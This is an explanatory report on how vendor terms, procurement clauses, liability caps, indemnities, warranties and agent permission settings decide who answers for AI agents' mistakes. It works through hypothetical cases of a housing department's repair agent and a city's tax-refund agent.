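# How procurement contracts and default settings decide who answers for AI agents

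## AI agents, the firms behind them and what accountability means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, accounts or other software. Businesses and public bodies use agents to answer customers, update records, write code and make purchases. When an agent makes a mistake, someone has to explain what happened, correct it and perhaps pay for the loss. General law partly determines who that is, but much also depends on arrangements made before the mistake, including the vendor's terms of sale, the clauses the buyer added at purchase and the agent's default settings.

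Governments have begun to treat accountability for AI agents as a practical problem. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents when it and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on adopting them.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A user who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, uses this example to show how short the causal chain used to be. An agent with access to the mailbox can look up the recipient, write the message and send it, and the causal chain may then be too long for either the user or the developer to follow. The user still sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the person's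 role goal autonomy and the machine's role solution autonomy.

There is no agreed definition beyond that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four criteria, all of which a product must meet. It must operate with little oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things in its environment, with write access to a computer and a choice of tools, which excludes systems that only converse. It must also cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks.

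Two AI agents can differ greatly in what they could do to a buyer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the set of systems the agent can reach and whether it can only read them or also alter them. Autonomy is how far it decides when and how to act. An agent that can write to a payments system but follows a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy. If it is told to use its own judgement instead, both are large. Autonomy also depends on how closely people oversee the agent. IMDA's scale runs from a person approving every step to a person merely observing, who may review the actions afterwards.

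A single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does everything from answering questions to acting on websites in one chat window, so a user may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside it.

### The supply chain, and what each party can see

Suppose a city's housing department buys an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests, and the agent cancels a request to fix a broken boiler because it mistakes the request for a duplicate. At least five parties contributed to that cancellation or are affected by it.

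The model developer trained the underlying AI model and controls what it learned. The developer knows the model's limits and many of the ways it fails, but has probably never heard of the housing department. The vendor built the product, or an integrator assembled it from other firms' parts. Whichever firm did this knows how the model, the instructions and the tools fit together. It also decides which permissions the product offers, what the software records, and the default autonomy setting, which is what the agent may do without asking a person unless someone changes the settings.

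The department is the buyer. It knows its tenants, its data and the consequences of a missed repair better than anyone upstream, and it decides whether to deploy the agent and which systems to connect it to. It usually cannot inspect the model. A caseworker, the individual user, knows the task and decides what to ask the agent to do and whether to grant any approvals it requests. The tenant, an affected third party, knows only that nobody came to fix the boiler and has no control over any part of the chain.

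Companies divide these roles in different ways. OpenAI both develops the model in ChatGPT Agent and sells the agent. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, has an agent builder called Breeze that runs only on OpenAI's models and lets business customers make agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. Other firms supply the tools an agent calls, and no company in the survey had much control over those. Almost all of the 30 products relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

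Documents use different names for these roles, which makes them easy to confuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that EU law distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, where the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the buyer. Some academic writers use "deployer" for the integrator between the model provider and the buyer. Singapore has since divided that middle role further. Its revised framework gives one set of responsibilities to platform providers and another to system providers and app developers, according to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

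### Accountability and liability

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost any civic virtue. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the European Union's institutions, Bovens (2007) wanted a definition narrow enough to test. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior, and the consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation. If no consequences were possible, the actor would only be volunteering information, but Bovens holds that they need not actually be imposed.

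In the boiler case, the actor is the housing department and the forum might be an ombudsman. The agent cannot be the actor, because Bovens has people and organisations in mind and software can hardly face consequences, even if it can generate text about its reasons.

The article distinguishes accountability from both transparency and control, and these distinctions are important for agents. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing a record does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. A buyer's observability, its ability to reconstruct what an agent did, with what authority and under which configuration, therefore provides only the evidence for an account. Control differs from accountability because it includes orders and limits that apply before an agent acts. Intervention capacity is the buyer's ability to stop or limit an agent, withdraw its access or reverse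 its actions. A button that halts an agent gives the buyer this capacity, but pressing it does not provide an explanation of what the agent did.

Bovens also asks why an actor should feel obliged to answer, and a contract is one possible reason. If the procurement contract entitles the department to demand an explanation from the vendor, the department becomes a forum as well as an actor. Without that entitlement, the vendor may still help as a courtesy.

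Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that being harmed through blameworthy action is almost always enough to entitle a person to a place in the forum, where they can demand explanations. By that standard the tenant has a claim on everyone whose blameworthy conduct contributed to the cancellation, but in practice the tenant will complain to the department. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts and auditors often get round this by holding the whole organisation to account and leaving it to deal with its own staff. That works tolerably well when everyone involved belongs to one organisation. With an AI agent, the people involved work for several firms, and the same approach holds the buyer to account, whoever was at fault.

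Liability, the legal duty to compensate for a loss, is only one of the consequences that accountability can carry. Either can occur without the other. The department's insurer might pay the tenant without anyone explaining the error, or an ombudsman might obtain a full explanation and an apology where no court would award damages. Both depend on evidence. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records cannot support an assessment of liability if they cannot show who controlled a given part of the workflow and when someone could have intervened.

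### Blame and the nearest person

People often assign blame before either process can finish. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named one common result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving two junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor systems more than they steer. One pulled the nose up when it needed to go down, while the other at one point pushed the opposite way, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew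 that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, though not yet on this aircraft, but American news coverage centred on the pilots.

Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the handover itself, so if that is where the problem lies, only the human can be said to have failed. A standard written years earlier has therefore limited who can be blamed. Terms in a procurement contract that make a user responsible for checking an agent's work can have the same effect.

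Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever the system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been looking at a phone. A person in a crumple zone can be at fault, but others who had as much control, or more, are overlooked.

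These few accidents were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Elish also gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to tell that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Errors by AI agents in offices may surface just as slowly, which could spare the caseworker blame. But if the caseworker clicked "approve", the system will have had their name on record from the first day.

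Elish's article covers public blame in the United States, not legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the term "liability sink" for the legal version, in which the nearest operator, such as a hospital doctor, bears the liability because that person is often the easiest to sue.

### The contract terms that do the allocating

A few standard terms in a contract for an agent mostly determine who answers for what it does. The examples below continue with the housing department's purchase.

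| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise that something about the product is true or will remain true | The vendor promises that the agent will perform as its documentation describes |
| Disclaimer | A refusal to give such a promise, or to accept responsibility for a stated outcome | The vendor does not promise that the agent's decisions will be accurate |
| Verification duty | A term that makes the buyer or user responsible for checking what the agent produces or does | The department must review cancellations |
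| Liability cap | The most a party must pay under the contract | The vendor pays no more than the past twelve months' fees |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims | The vendor covers the department if someone sues it for copyright infringement over the agent's output |
| Flow-down | A requirement that a contractor impose a term on its own suppliers | The vendor must oblige the model developer to report security incidents |
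| Order of precedence | The clause that settles which document prevails in a conflict | The department's clauses prevail over the vendor's online terms |
| Audit right | A right to inspect records or systems to check compliance | The department may examine the log of the agent's actions |

A contract generally binds only the parties who made it, though most legal systems allow exceptions, for instance where the parties clearly meant to give an outsider a right. The tenant never agreed to the vendor's liability cap, so the cap does not by itself limit the tenant's claim against the vendor, if the law gives the tenant one at all. An indemnity from the vendor lets the department recover money afterwards, but it does not stop the tenant from suing the department. If the department's only contract is with the vendor, it has no contractual right to ask the model developer for anything. The usual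 remedy is a flow-down clause, but even then the developer normally owes the duty to the vendor, so the department has to press the vendor to enforce it.

### Decisions that come before the first action

Contracts allocate responsibility in stages. The vendor has usually accepted the model developer's terms before the department gets involved, and it can hardly pass on rights it didn't get from the developer. The department then accepts the vendor's terms. At this point the parties can set what the vendor promises, what the department must check and how much either could owe the other.

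A buyer with enough leverage, or with procurement rules to follow, adds its own clauses. In a public tender, these may come first, as conditions that bidders must meet. They can give the buyer audit rights, or require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model or help investigate an incident. IMDA advises organisations to clarify in their contracts how the parties divide obligations, including those on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain. The buyer's clauses all depend on the contract's order of precedence, because an audit right is of little use if a conflicting sentence in the vendor's online terms prevails over it.

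After the lawyers have done their part, administrators grant the agent its permissions. Their choices limit the damage it can do, because an agent that can read the repairs database but not write to it cannot cancel repairs. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the minimum access it needs, and recording who delegated authority to it. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to grant an agent more authority than they hold themselves. Administrators also set approval gates, which hold an action back until a person or a program approves it. IMDA suggests gates before irreversible steps such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. These gates prevent some errors, but in setting them administrators also determine in advance which employee will have approved the errors that get through.

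Logging comes last and tends to get the least attention, but it limits what all the earlier decisions can achieve. An audit right only entitles the department to see records that exist. If nobody configured the agent to record its tool calls, or if the product cannot do so, no contract clause can supply those records after the boiler complaint arrives.

A vendor can update an agent's model, and an administrator can connect a new tool without a lawyer knowing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists updates, reconfiguration and new tools as events that should prompt a review of who oversees what.

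### Why the allocation is hidden

Many vendors publish their terms, and an administrator can look up the settings, but the people who don't know how these divide responsibility are often the ones who end up answering for the agent. In the housing department, a procurement officer agreed to the contract and an administrator chose the permissions. The caseworker who approved the cancellation probably did neither, and the manager who has to write to the tenant may not know that a verification duty exists until the vendor's lawyers cite it. IMDA asks organisations to tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what their own responsibilities are. That would help the caseworker, but it doesn't cover the contract terms that decide who pays.

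The tenant is even further removed and may not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and found that 21 had no documented default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to the customer. The survey relied on public information as of the end of 2025, so some of those products may disclose more than their documentation shows. Without disclosure, the tenant has the strongest reason to ask for an explanation but cannot know what to ask about.

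## What vendors' standard terms say about an agent's actions

Unless the housing department negotiated its own contract, it bought its agent on the vendor's standard terms. Vendors wrote much of the usual wording for products that generate text for a person to read, and have only partly adapted it to products that take actions.

### Ownership and responsibility in coding tools

Coding assistants are a useful place to start because many that once suggested single lines of code are now agents that rewrite whole programs. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine such tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor. Treude checked an existing catalogue of 90 coding assistants against industry lists and selected tools whose terms were public. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses along four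 dimensions: who owns the inputs and outputs, who is responsible and liable, what the vendor may do with the data, and whether the wording anticipates automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

Treude found that all nine providers give users whatever rights the vendor has in the generated code and make them responsible for whether it works and is lawful. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, give users ownership of the output and require them to check its accuracy. Replit warns that its generated code may be "erroneous or incomplete" and accepts no responsibility for accuracy, while GitHub leaves users to make sure that Copilot's suggestions are lawful. The providers differ more in how they treat data. Replit may train language models on what users publish in public apps, whereas JetBrains separates users' own content from anonymised statistics about how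 they use the product.

Under these terms, a programmer who accepts one suggested line has the same responsibility as one who leaves an agent to restructure a program overnight. Treude describes this as "effectively collapsing 'delegation' into 'use'", because the terms treat whatever the agent does as an extension of the user's intent. Developers may not realise they have this responsibility, since product interfaces rarely show these obligations and many people see the terms only when they create an account.

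Treude calls the findings preliminary, and the documents are mixed. Some are consumer terms, including Anthropic's, and the only one for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a service level agreement from 2023. But the main pattern also appears outside programming. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) applied 59 questions to the consumer terms of six AI services, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, as they stood in November 2025. None of the six companies gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All could change the service without notice, and all made users responsible for outputs without giving them information about how the model works or any control over it.

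### From output to action

A duty to check output rests on the assumption that someone reads it before anything happens. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its terms for business customers, require the customer to decide, "before using or sharing Outputs", whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them.

An agent may not leave time for anyone to check its output before use. The language model inside it only generates text, but the surrounding software treats some of that text as commands. When the model in the housing department's agent generates an instruction to cancel a repair request, the software passes it to the repairs database, which carries it out. This may take only milliseconds unless someone has added an approval step. Without one, the caseworker can only review cancellations that have already happened, though that might still get the boiler fixed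 sooner.

The difficulty grows when an agent takes several steps. It may look up a tenant, compare two requests, cancel one and send a message, and a person who checks only the message will miss a mistake in the comparison. Treude suggests attaching responsibility to separate events, such as starting a task, approving a plan, carrying out a change and putting it into service. The caseworker might then answer for starting the task, and the administrator who let the agent cancel requests unsupervised would answer for the missing approval. The terms Treude read do not divide responsibility this way.

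Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) distinguish "Outputs", which are responses, from "Actions", which the service takes on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The user is responsible for all Actions and acknowledges that these may not "operate as you intended". The user also promises that directing Claude to act will not break any applicable law, although Claude chooses many of the steps after the user makes that promise.

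Another clause warns users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". This is sensible advice for text, but it is harder to see how a user could follow it when an agent has deleted a file. The clause reads like a warning about text with the word "Actions" added. Treude found that programmers using coding tools take responsibility for the generated code but also own it. That exchange does not work for an action such as cancelling a repair request, which produces nothing for the user to own.

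The word "action" in vendors' terms doesn't always mean something an agent does. In the section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) on customised versions of ChatGPT, an "Action" is an outside website or service that the chatbot interacts with. A buyer who compares vendors by searching their terms for "action" could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Business terms in late 2026

OpenAI's business customers accept a general Services Agreement and the Service terms, which add rules for particular products. The version dated 13 November 2026 has a section on "dots and related agentic features", which take actions and share content on a user's behalf. Under this section, the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give these features and is responsible for the actions the features take. The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential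 consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. OpenAI does not specify whether that review should come before or after the action.

Under OpenAI's terms, the user is responsible for purchases the agent makes, must monitor the accounts involved and must promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. The section on purchases gives no equivalent way to raise an error with OpenAI. Users are also solely responsible for what they do through apps connected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns them in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have read its terms.

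The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement adds a more general duty, making the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate. OpenAI does warrant that the services will conform in all material respects to their documentation. That could help a buyer whose agent skips an approval step described in the documentation, but not the housing department if its agent works as documented and makes a bad decision, because OpenAI does not guarantee that content will be accurate. OpenAI has since reissued the agreement, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same refusal to guarantee accuracy in July 2026. OpenAI gives no warranties for beta features.

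Anthropic's commercial terms, by contrast, do not mention actions. Yet according to Anthropic's index of its terms, they cover business use of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which act on a user's files and software. The *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the commercial terms, have no clause on agents' actions either. A private individual with a Claude subscription therefore gets a clearer statement about actions than a company does.

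A dispute over a business customer's agent would fall under more broadly worded clauses. The model's instruction to cancel a repair is arguably an "Output", which Anthropic defines as a response that its services generate, and the customer must evaluate outputs before use. The customer is also responsible for "all activity under its account", but the cancellation happens in the department's own database, and it is not obvious that this counts as activity under an Anthropic account. Courts often read ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, which would favour the customer, but under the terms neither party counts as the drafter. The customer would also have little to claim against Anthropic, which provides its services and outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate or free of errors.

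Companies that add agents to existing business products differ in how much liability they accept. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* summarises several sets of terms. Docker, which sells tools for packaging and running software, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does or fails to do, whether or not it was authorised or foreseeable. Splunk, whose software monitors companies' computer systems, expects customers to review and approve the actions its AI generates, but appears to accept responsibility for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes in terms, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. If its summary is right, a vendor can ask customers to supervise an agent and still be responsible for some of the agent's faults.

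| Terms and date | Are agents or actions mentioned? | Who must check? | What does the vendor warrant? | What can the vendor change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Services Agreement (May 2025 version, since reissued), with the Service terms (13 November 2026) | Yes, in a section on agentic features | The customer evaluates outputs and the user reviews actions | The service matches its documentation | The terms, with 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers the effect material; the service, with notice if it loses significant functionality |
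| Anthropic, business terms (in force November 2026) | No | The customer | Nothing about accuracy or freedom from errors | The terms, 30 days after posting; the service comes "as available" |
| Anthropic, consumer terms (8 October 2025) | Yes, with a definition of "Actions" | The user | Nothing | The terms, by posting or notice; the service, without notice |
| Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, consumer terms (November 2025), from Pandit and colleagues | Not one of the study's questions | The user is responsible for outputs | Nothing about performance, stability or accuracy | The terms, with 30 days' notice; the service, without notice |
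| Splunk, terms for agentic features (date not given), from PromptArmor | Yes | The customer reviews and approves actions | Splunk appears to answer for defects in its AI features | Not covered in the summary |

The Gemini and Copilot entries describe the terms consumers accept. Pandit and colleagues excluded enterprise services, so a city that buys an agent from Google or Microsoft may get different terms.

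The terms a buyer accepted can also change. Anthropic's updates take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if a change in the law prompted them. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI decides whether an update is important enough to need 30 days' notice. A customer with a signed order form keeps the older terms for what it has already bought, but a newly launched feature is covered by the terms in effect when someone starts using it. A caseworker who tries out a new agent could therefore subject the department to terms its lawyers have never read.

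The buyer can't change these terms by attaching its own conditions to a purchase order, because under the same OpenAI agreement any terms in a customer's purchase order are "null and void". The order form that both sides sign takes precedence over OpenAI's other documents, so a buyer that wants different rules for agents needs to get them written into that form.

### Terms of the websites an agent visits

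An agent may also be subject to terms that nobody considered when the buyer chose the product. Suppose the housing department lets its agent pay heating contractors through a bank's website. By September 2026, JPMorgan Chase had added a section on AI agents to its *Terms of use*. An agent may use the bank's systems only if it identifies itself as an AI agent at all times, labels its traffic and answers truthfully when asked whether it is human. The bank can block any agent at its discretion.

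JPMorgan Chase's terms make whoever uses an agent, or enables its use, responsible for errors that result when it misinterprets their instructions, for unintended actions, and for cases where the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". OpenAI's wording is narrower because it makes users responsible for actions an agent takes "on your behalf". A user might argue that a payment nobody asked for was not made on their behalf. JPMorgan Chase's wording leaves little room for that argument.

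The clause also departs from how the law usually treats human representatives. If a member of staff made a payment without permission, a court would normally ask whether the bank had good reason to believe that the person was authorised. The clause is meant to settle that question in advance. It may not always succeed, because the bank treats mere use of its website as acceptance of the terms, and any other agreement a customer has with the bank takes precedence over them. An account agreement might therefore divide the loss differently.

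PromptArmor points out that nobody can guarantee that a language model will always answer truthfully when asked if it is human. Labelling the agent's requests is easier, because ordinary code can attach a label to each one. In a ready-made product, however, the vendor usually controls that code, so the department would be promising the bank something that only the vendor can deliver. The vendor's standard terms may contain no matching promise to the department. The bank's clause might also cover the vendor, as a firm that enables the agent's use, but it does not divide responsibility between the department and the vendor.

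Instacart, a grocery delivery company, has a clause similar to JPMorgan Chase's. ConductAtlas quotes it as saying that customers connect outside automated systems at their own risk and that such tools may "act inconsistently with your intent". Platforms have good reason to include these clauses, because they did not choose the visiting agent, cannot inspect it and may not know it is there.

OpenAI directs users to raise payment errors with their bank. If the bank's terms resemble JPMorgan Chase's, the bank can reply that the customer is responsible for the agent's errors. Each company has a plausible reason for declining responsibility, but together their terms leave the department with all of it unless the law or another contract provides otherwise.

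### How far ordinary software practice justifies the terms

Vendors can fairly reply that software companies sold products "as is" long before there were AI agents. Pandit and colleagues cite research by Loos and Luzak, who found limits on liability and one-sided rights to change the service in the terms of online companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter. Vendors also have a practical reason for such terms, because a company that sells a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or run a payroll. The customer knows the intended use and controls the agent's permissions. In the boiler case, for example, the department chose to let an agent cancel repair requests.

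Loos and Luzak thought the terms they examined, though common, were unlikely to pass the EU's fairness test for consumer contracts. But that test protects consumers, so it would be of little help to a city department.

The argument from knowledge is stronger, but it justifies only part of what the vendors ask for. The department doesn't know how often the model mistakes two similar requests for duplicates, and the developer and the vendor are better placed to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic also prohibit business customers from reverse engineering their services, so a buyer can test an agent from the outside but has limited ways to find out why it fails. It seems reasonable to hold the department responsible for the task it chose, the permissions it granted and its decision not to require approval, but that doesn't explain why it should also be responsible for a weakness in the model that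 it had no way to discover.

Vendors make customers responsible for checking a product's output even when they know what the product is for. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, and its terms tell users always to verify the information and to use their own professional judgement about patients. That duty is defensible there because a doctor can read an answer, compare it with the patient's records and ignore it. A firm that sells a ready-made agent for handling repairs also knows its product's purpose, but if the agent cancels requests by itself, the caseworker has no such chance to disagree. The duty is reasonable when the product gives someone the time and information to carry it out.

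Updates weaken the vendors' case further. A careful department might test an agent on a few hundred old repair requests before trusting it with new ones. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement entitles the customer to notice of an update only if the update materially reduces the service's functionality, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate. An update that made the agent slightly quicker to treat similar requests as duplicates would probably not require notice. The department's tests would then be out of date without anyone knowing, and the department would still be responsible for checking the results.

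## Who pays for a loss under caps, indemnities and insurance

A buyer that loses money through an agent's mistake can try to recover it from the vendor. The buyer will usually get back much less than it lost, and under some contracts nothing, because the contract reduces the claim at several points.

### How a claim against the vendor shrinks

Suppose a city buys an agent to refund overpaid local taxes, and the agent sends money to people who were not owed a refund. The city must first show that the vendor broke a promise. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement warrants only that the services match their documentation, so the city probably has no claim if the agent simply misjudged who had overpaid. Anthropic's commercial terms lack even that warranty, so a claim for breach of warranty would fail. The city could allege negligence instead, but Anthropic's limits on liability apply to negligence too.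 Both companies send disputes to private arbitration.

If the city can show a breach, it must then show that its loss was direct. Lawyers generally call a loss direct if it follows naturally from the breach, and indirect or consequential if it depends on the buyer's particular circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude indirect loss, including lost profits, and Anthropic also lists lost data and the cost of buying a substitute. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for buyers from the law firm Clifford Chance, says these are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, for instance when it misprices a product or deletes a database.

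The liability cap then applies to whatever loss remains. OpenAI limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Because only money already paid counts, a customer billed monthly whose agent fails after three months has a cap of a quarter of the annual price. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and the January 2026 version of its terms keeps those exceptions, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Anthropic also caps liability at twelve months' fees but makes no exception for gross negligence. Some statutes void such limits.

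Neither company's cap applies to its indemnities, but these cover only claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. If the refund agent sent a resident's bank details to a stranger and the resident sued, the indemnities would not cover the city. OpenAI's indemnity for output also does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features, and it never covers beta services.

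OpenAI's indemnity also does not apply where the customer used the output in combination with products that OpenAI did not provide. This condition could matter more for agents, because they work by passing a model's output to other software, and a strict reading would leave many of them without cover. Anthropic withdraws its indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

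Customers also give indemnities. A vendor that builds a refund agent on OpenAI's models must cover third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to the vendor's application, and the cap does not limit that duty. But if the model performs badly, the vendor can normally recover at most a year's fees from OpenAI.

### An $840,000 mistake

Say the city pays $240,000 a year for the agent, which issues 4,000 wrong refunds averaging $450, or $1.8 million in total. The city recovers 70% of that, leaving $540,000 missing, and spends another $300,000 on tracing payments, writing to residents and correcting its accounts. Its loss is $840,000.

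| Outcome of the claim | Vendor pays | City bears |
|---|---|---|
| No warranty breached | $0 | $840,000 |
| Breach, with a cap of one year's fees | $240,000 | $600,000 |
| Breach, with a cap of three times annual fees | $720,000 | $120,000 |
| Breach, with a cap of three times annual fees, but the clean-up counts as indirect loss | $540,000 | $300,000 |
| Breach, with no cap and no excluded loss | $840,000 | $0 |

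The missing refunds alone exceed the one-year cap, so under that cap it makes no difference whether the clean-up counts as direct or indirect loss. Under the higher cap, the city can recover $180,000 more if the clean-up counts as direct. A buyer that negotiates a higher cap should therefore also get the contract to list clean-up costs as direct loss, though the higher cap only helps if the buyer can show a breach.

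A cap also leaves the city to bear the excess when a rare, very large loss goes above it. If the city proved a breach that cost it $100,000 in direct loss, the vendor would pay all of it, because that is below the cap. In ordinary insurance, by contrast, the policyholder pays the first part of a loss and the insurer covers most of the rest.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Liability also affects what people do before anything goes wrong. A common argument in the economics of law is that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the whole harm, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

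Suppose the refund failure has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and the vendor could prevent it for a year by spending $20,000 on better testing. A vendor liable for the full $840,000 would pay an average of $42,000 a year, so the testing is worth buying. Under the one-year cap it would pay an average of only $12,000, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. The cap would have to exceed $400,000, or about one and two-thirds times the annual fee, for the testing to save the vendor money. If the failure breaches no warranty, the vendor expects to pay nothing, and its only reason to act is the fear of losing customers.

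One reply is that the city could pay the vendor to make the fix. Under the one-year cap, the city's expected loss is $30,000 a year. The vendor would save $12,000 in expected liability by making the fix, so it needs only $8,000 more to break even. Any payment between $8,000 and $30,000 would leave both sides better off, so on this view the cap affects who pays for the fix but not whether it happens.

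The reply works only if the city can verify that the vendor did the work. A vendor that accepted $10,000 and did nothing would avoid spending $20,000 and take on only $12,000 in expected liability, so it would gain by cheating. A year without trouble would be weak evidence that the vendor had done the work, because the chance of such a year was 95% even without it. The city would need test results, or permission to run its own tests on the updated agent, and it would need staff who could interpret the results.

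The example also assumes that the vendor has one customer. If the vendor sold the same agent to ten cities on the same terms and one fix protected them all, its expected liability under the caps would be $120,000, and it would gain from making the fix even without extra payment. One-year caps therefore weaken the vendor's incentives most when a fault is specific to one buyer's set-up, while missing warranties weaken them regardless of the number of customers.

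Having many customers also gives the vendor its best argument for a cap. A single bad update could cause wrong refunds in every city at once, and a vendor that owed each city $840,000 might go bankrupt and pay none of them in full. Unlimited liability would also raise its prices. In this example, the vendor would need only an extra $8,000 in fees, because it would spend $20,000 on a fix and avoid $12,000 in expected payouts. But if no cheap fix existed, it would need to charge at least $30,000 more a year, and the city would in effect be buying insurance from it.

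The buyer can sometimes prevent a loss more cheaply than the vendor can. The city could set a daily limit on refunds or have someone check the weekly total. If its staff had stopped the agent after 400 wrong refunds, the loss would have been $54,000 instead of $540,000. The city would have less reason to monitor refunds if it expected the vendor to pay for every loss.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a paper about agents that act inside people's accounts on shopping sites and other platforms, similarly proposes that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, unsafe automation under the provider's control and failure to keep required logs. The account holder would answer for things such as fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required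 warning, which is far less than customers take on under vendors' standard terms.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not yield a unique liability rule, so this division is their policy proposal rather than a result of the model. It would not clearly settle the refund case, because the agent had authority to issue refunds and the city would have to argue that the automation was unsafe. Zhang and Xu also suggest requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help if the provider could not otherwise pay.

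### How common caps and warranties are

There is little evidence on what vendors agree to. The main figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, uses TermScout's data to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent online. The article gives no date, but State of AI, a website that compiles such research, places it in March 2025.

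| Term | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack also found that 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

Caps were almost as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI vendors' contracts, but warranties differed more. In the refund example, the lack of a warranty costs the city more than the one-year cap does, because without a warranty the city can claim nothing. OpenAI's agreement is better than most on warranties.

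These percentages need some caution because Mack describes the AI contracts only as a sampling, without giving their number, and the data predate many of the agents now on sale. The article also does not separate vendors' standard forms from contracts that customers had negotiated. An earlier analysis in Legal Evolution (2022) did, using TermScout data on 880 vendor forms, 117 customer forms and 289 negotiated agreements. Vendors' forms show where negotiations start, and the analysis treated only the negotiated agreements as proof of what the market accepts.

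State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* credits a law firm's analysis for a stronger claim, that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's subscription fee. Mack's article does not support this claim because it gives no figure for the size of the caps. For the refund agent, a one-month cap would be $20,000.

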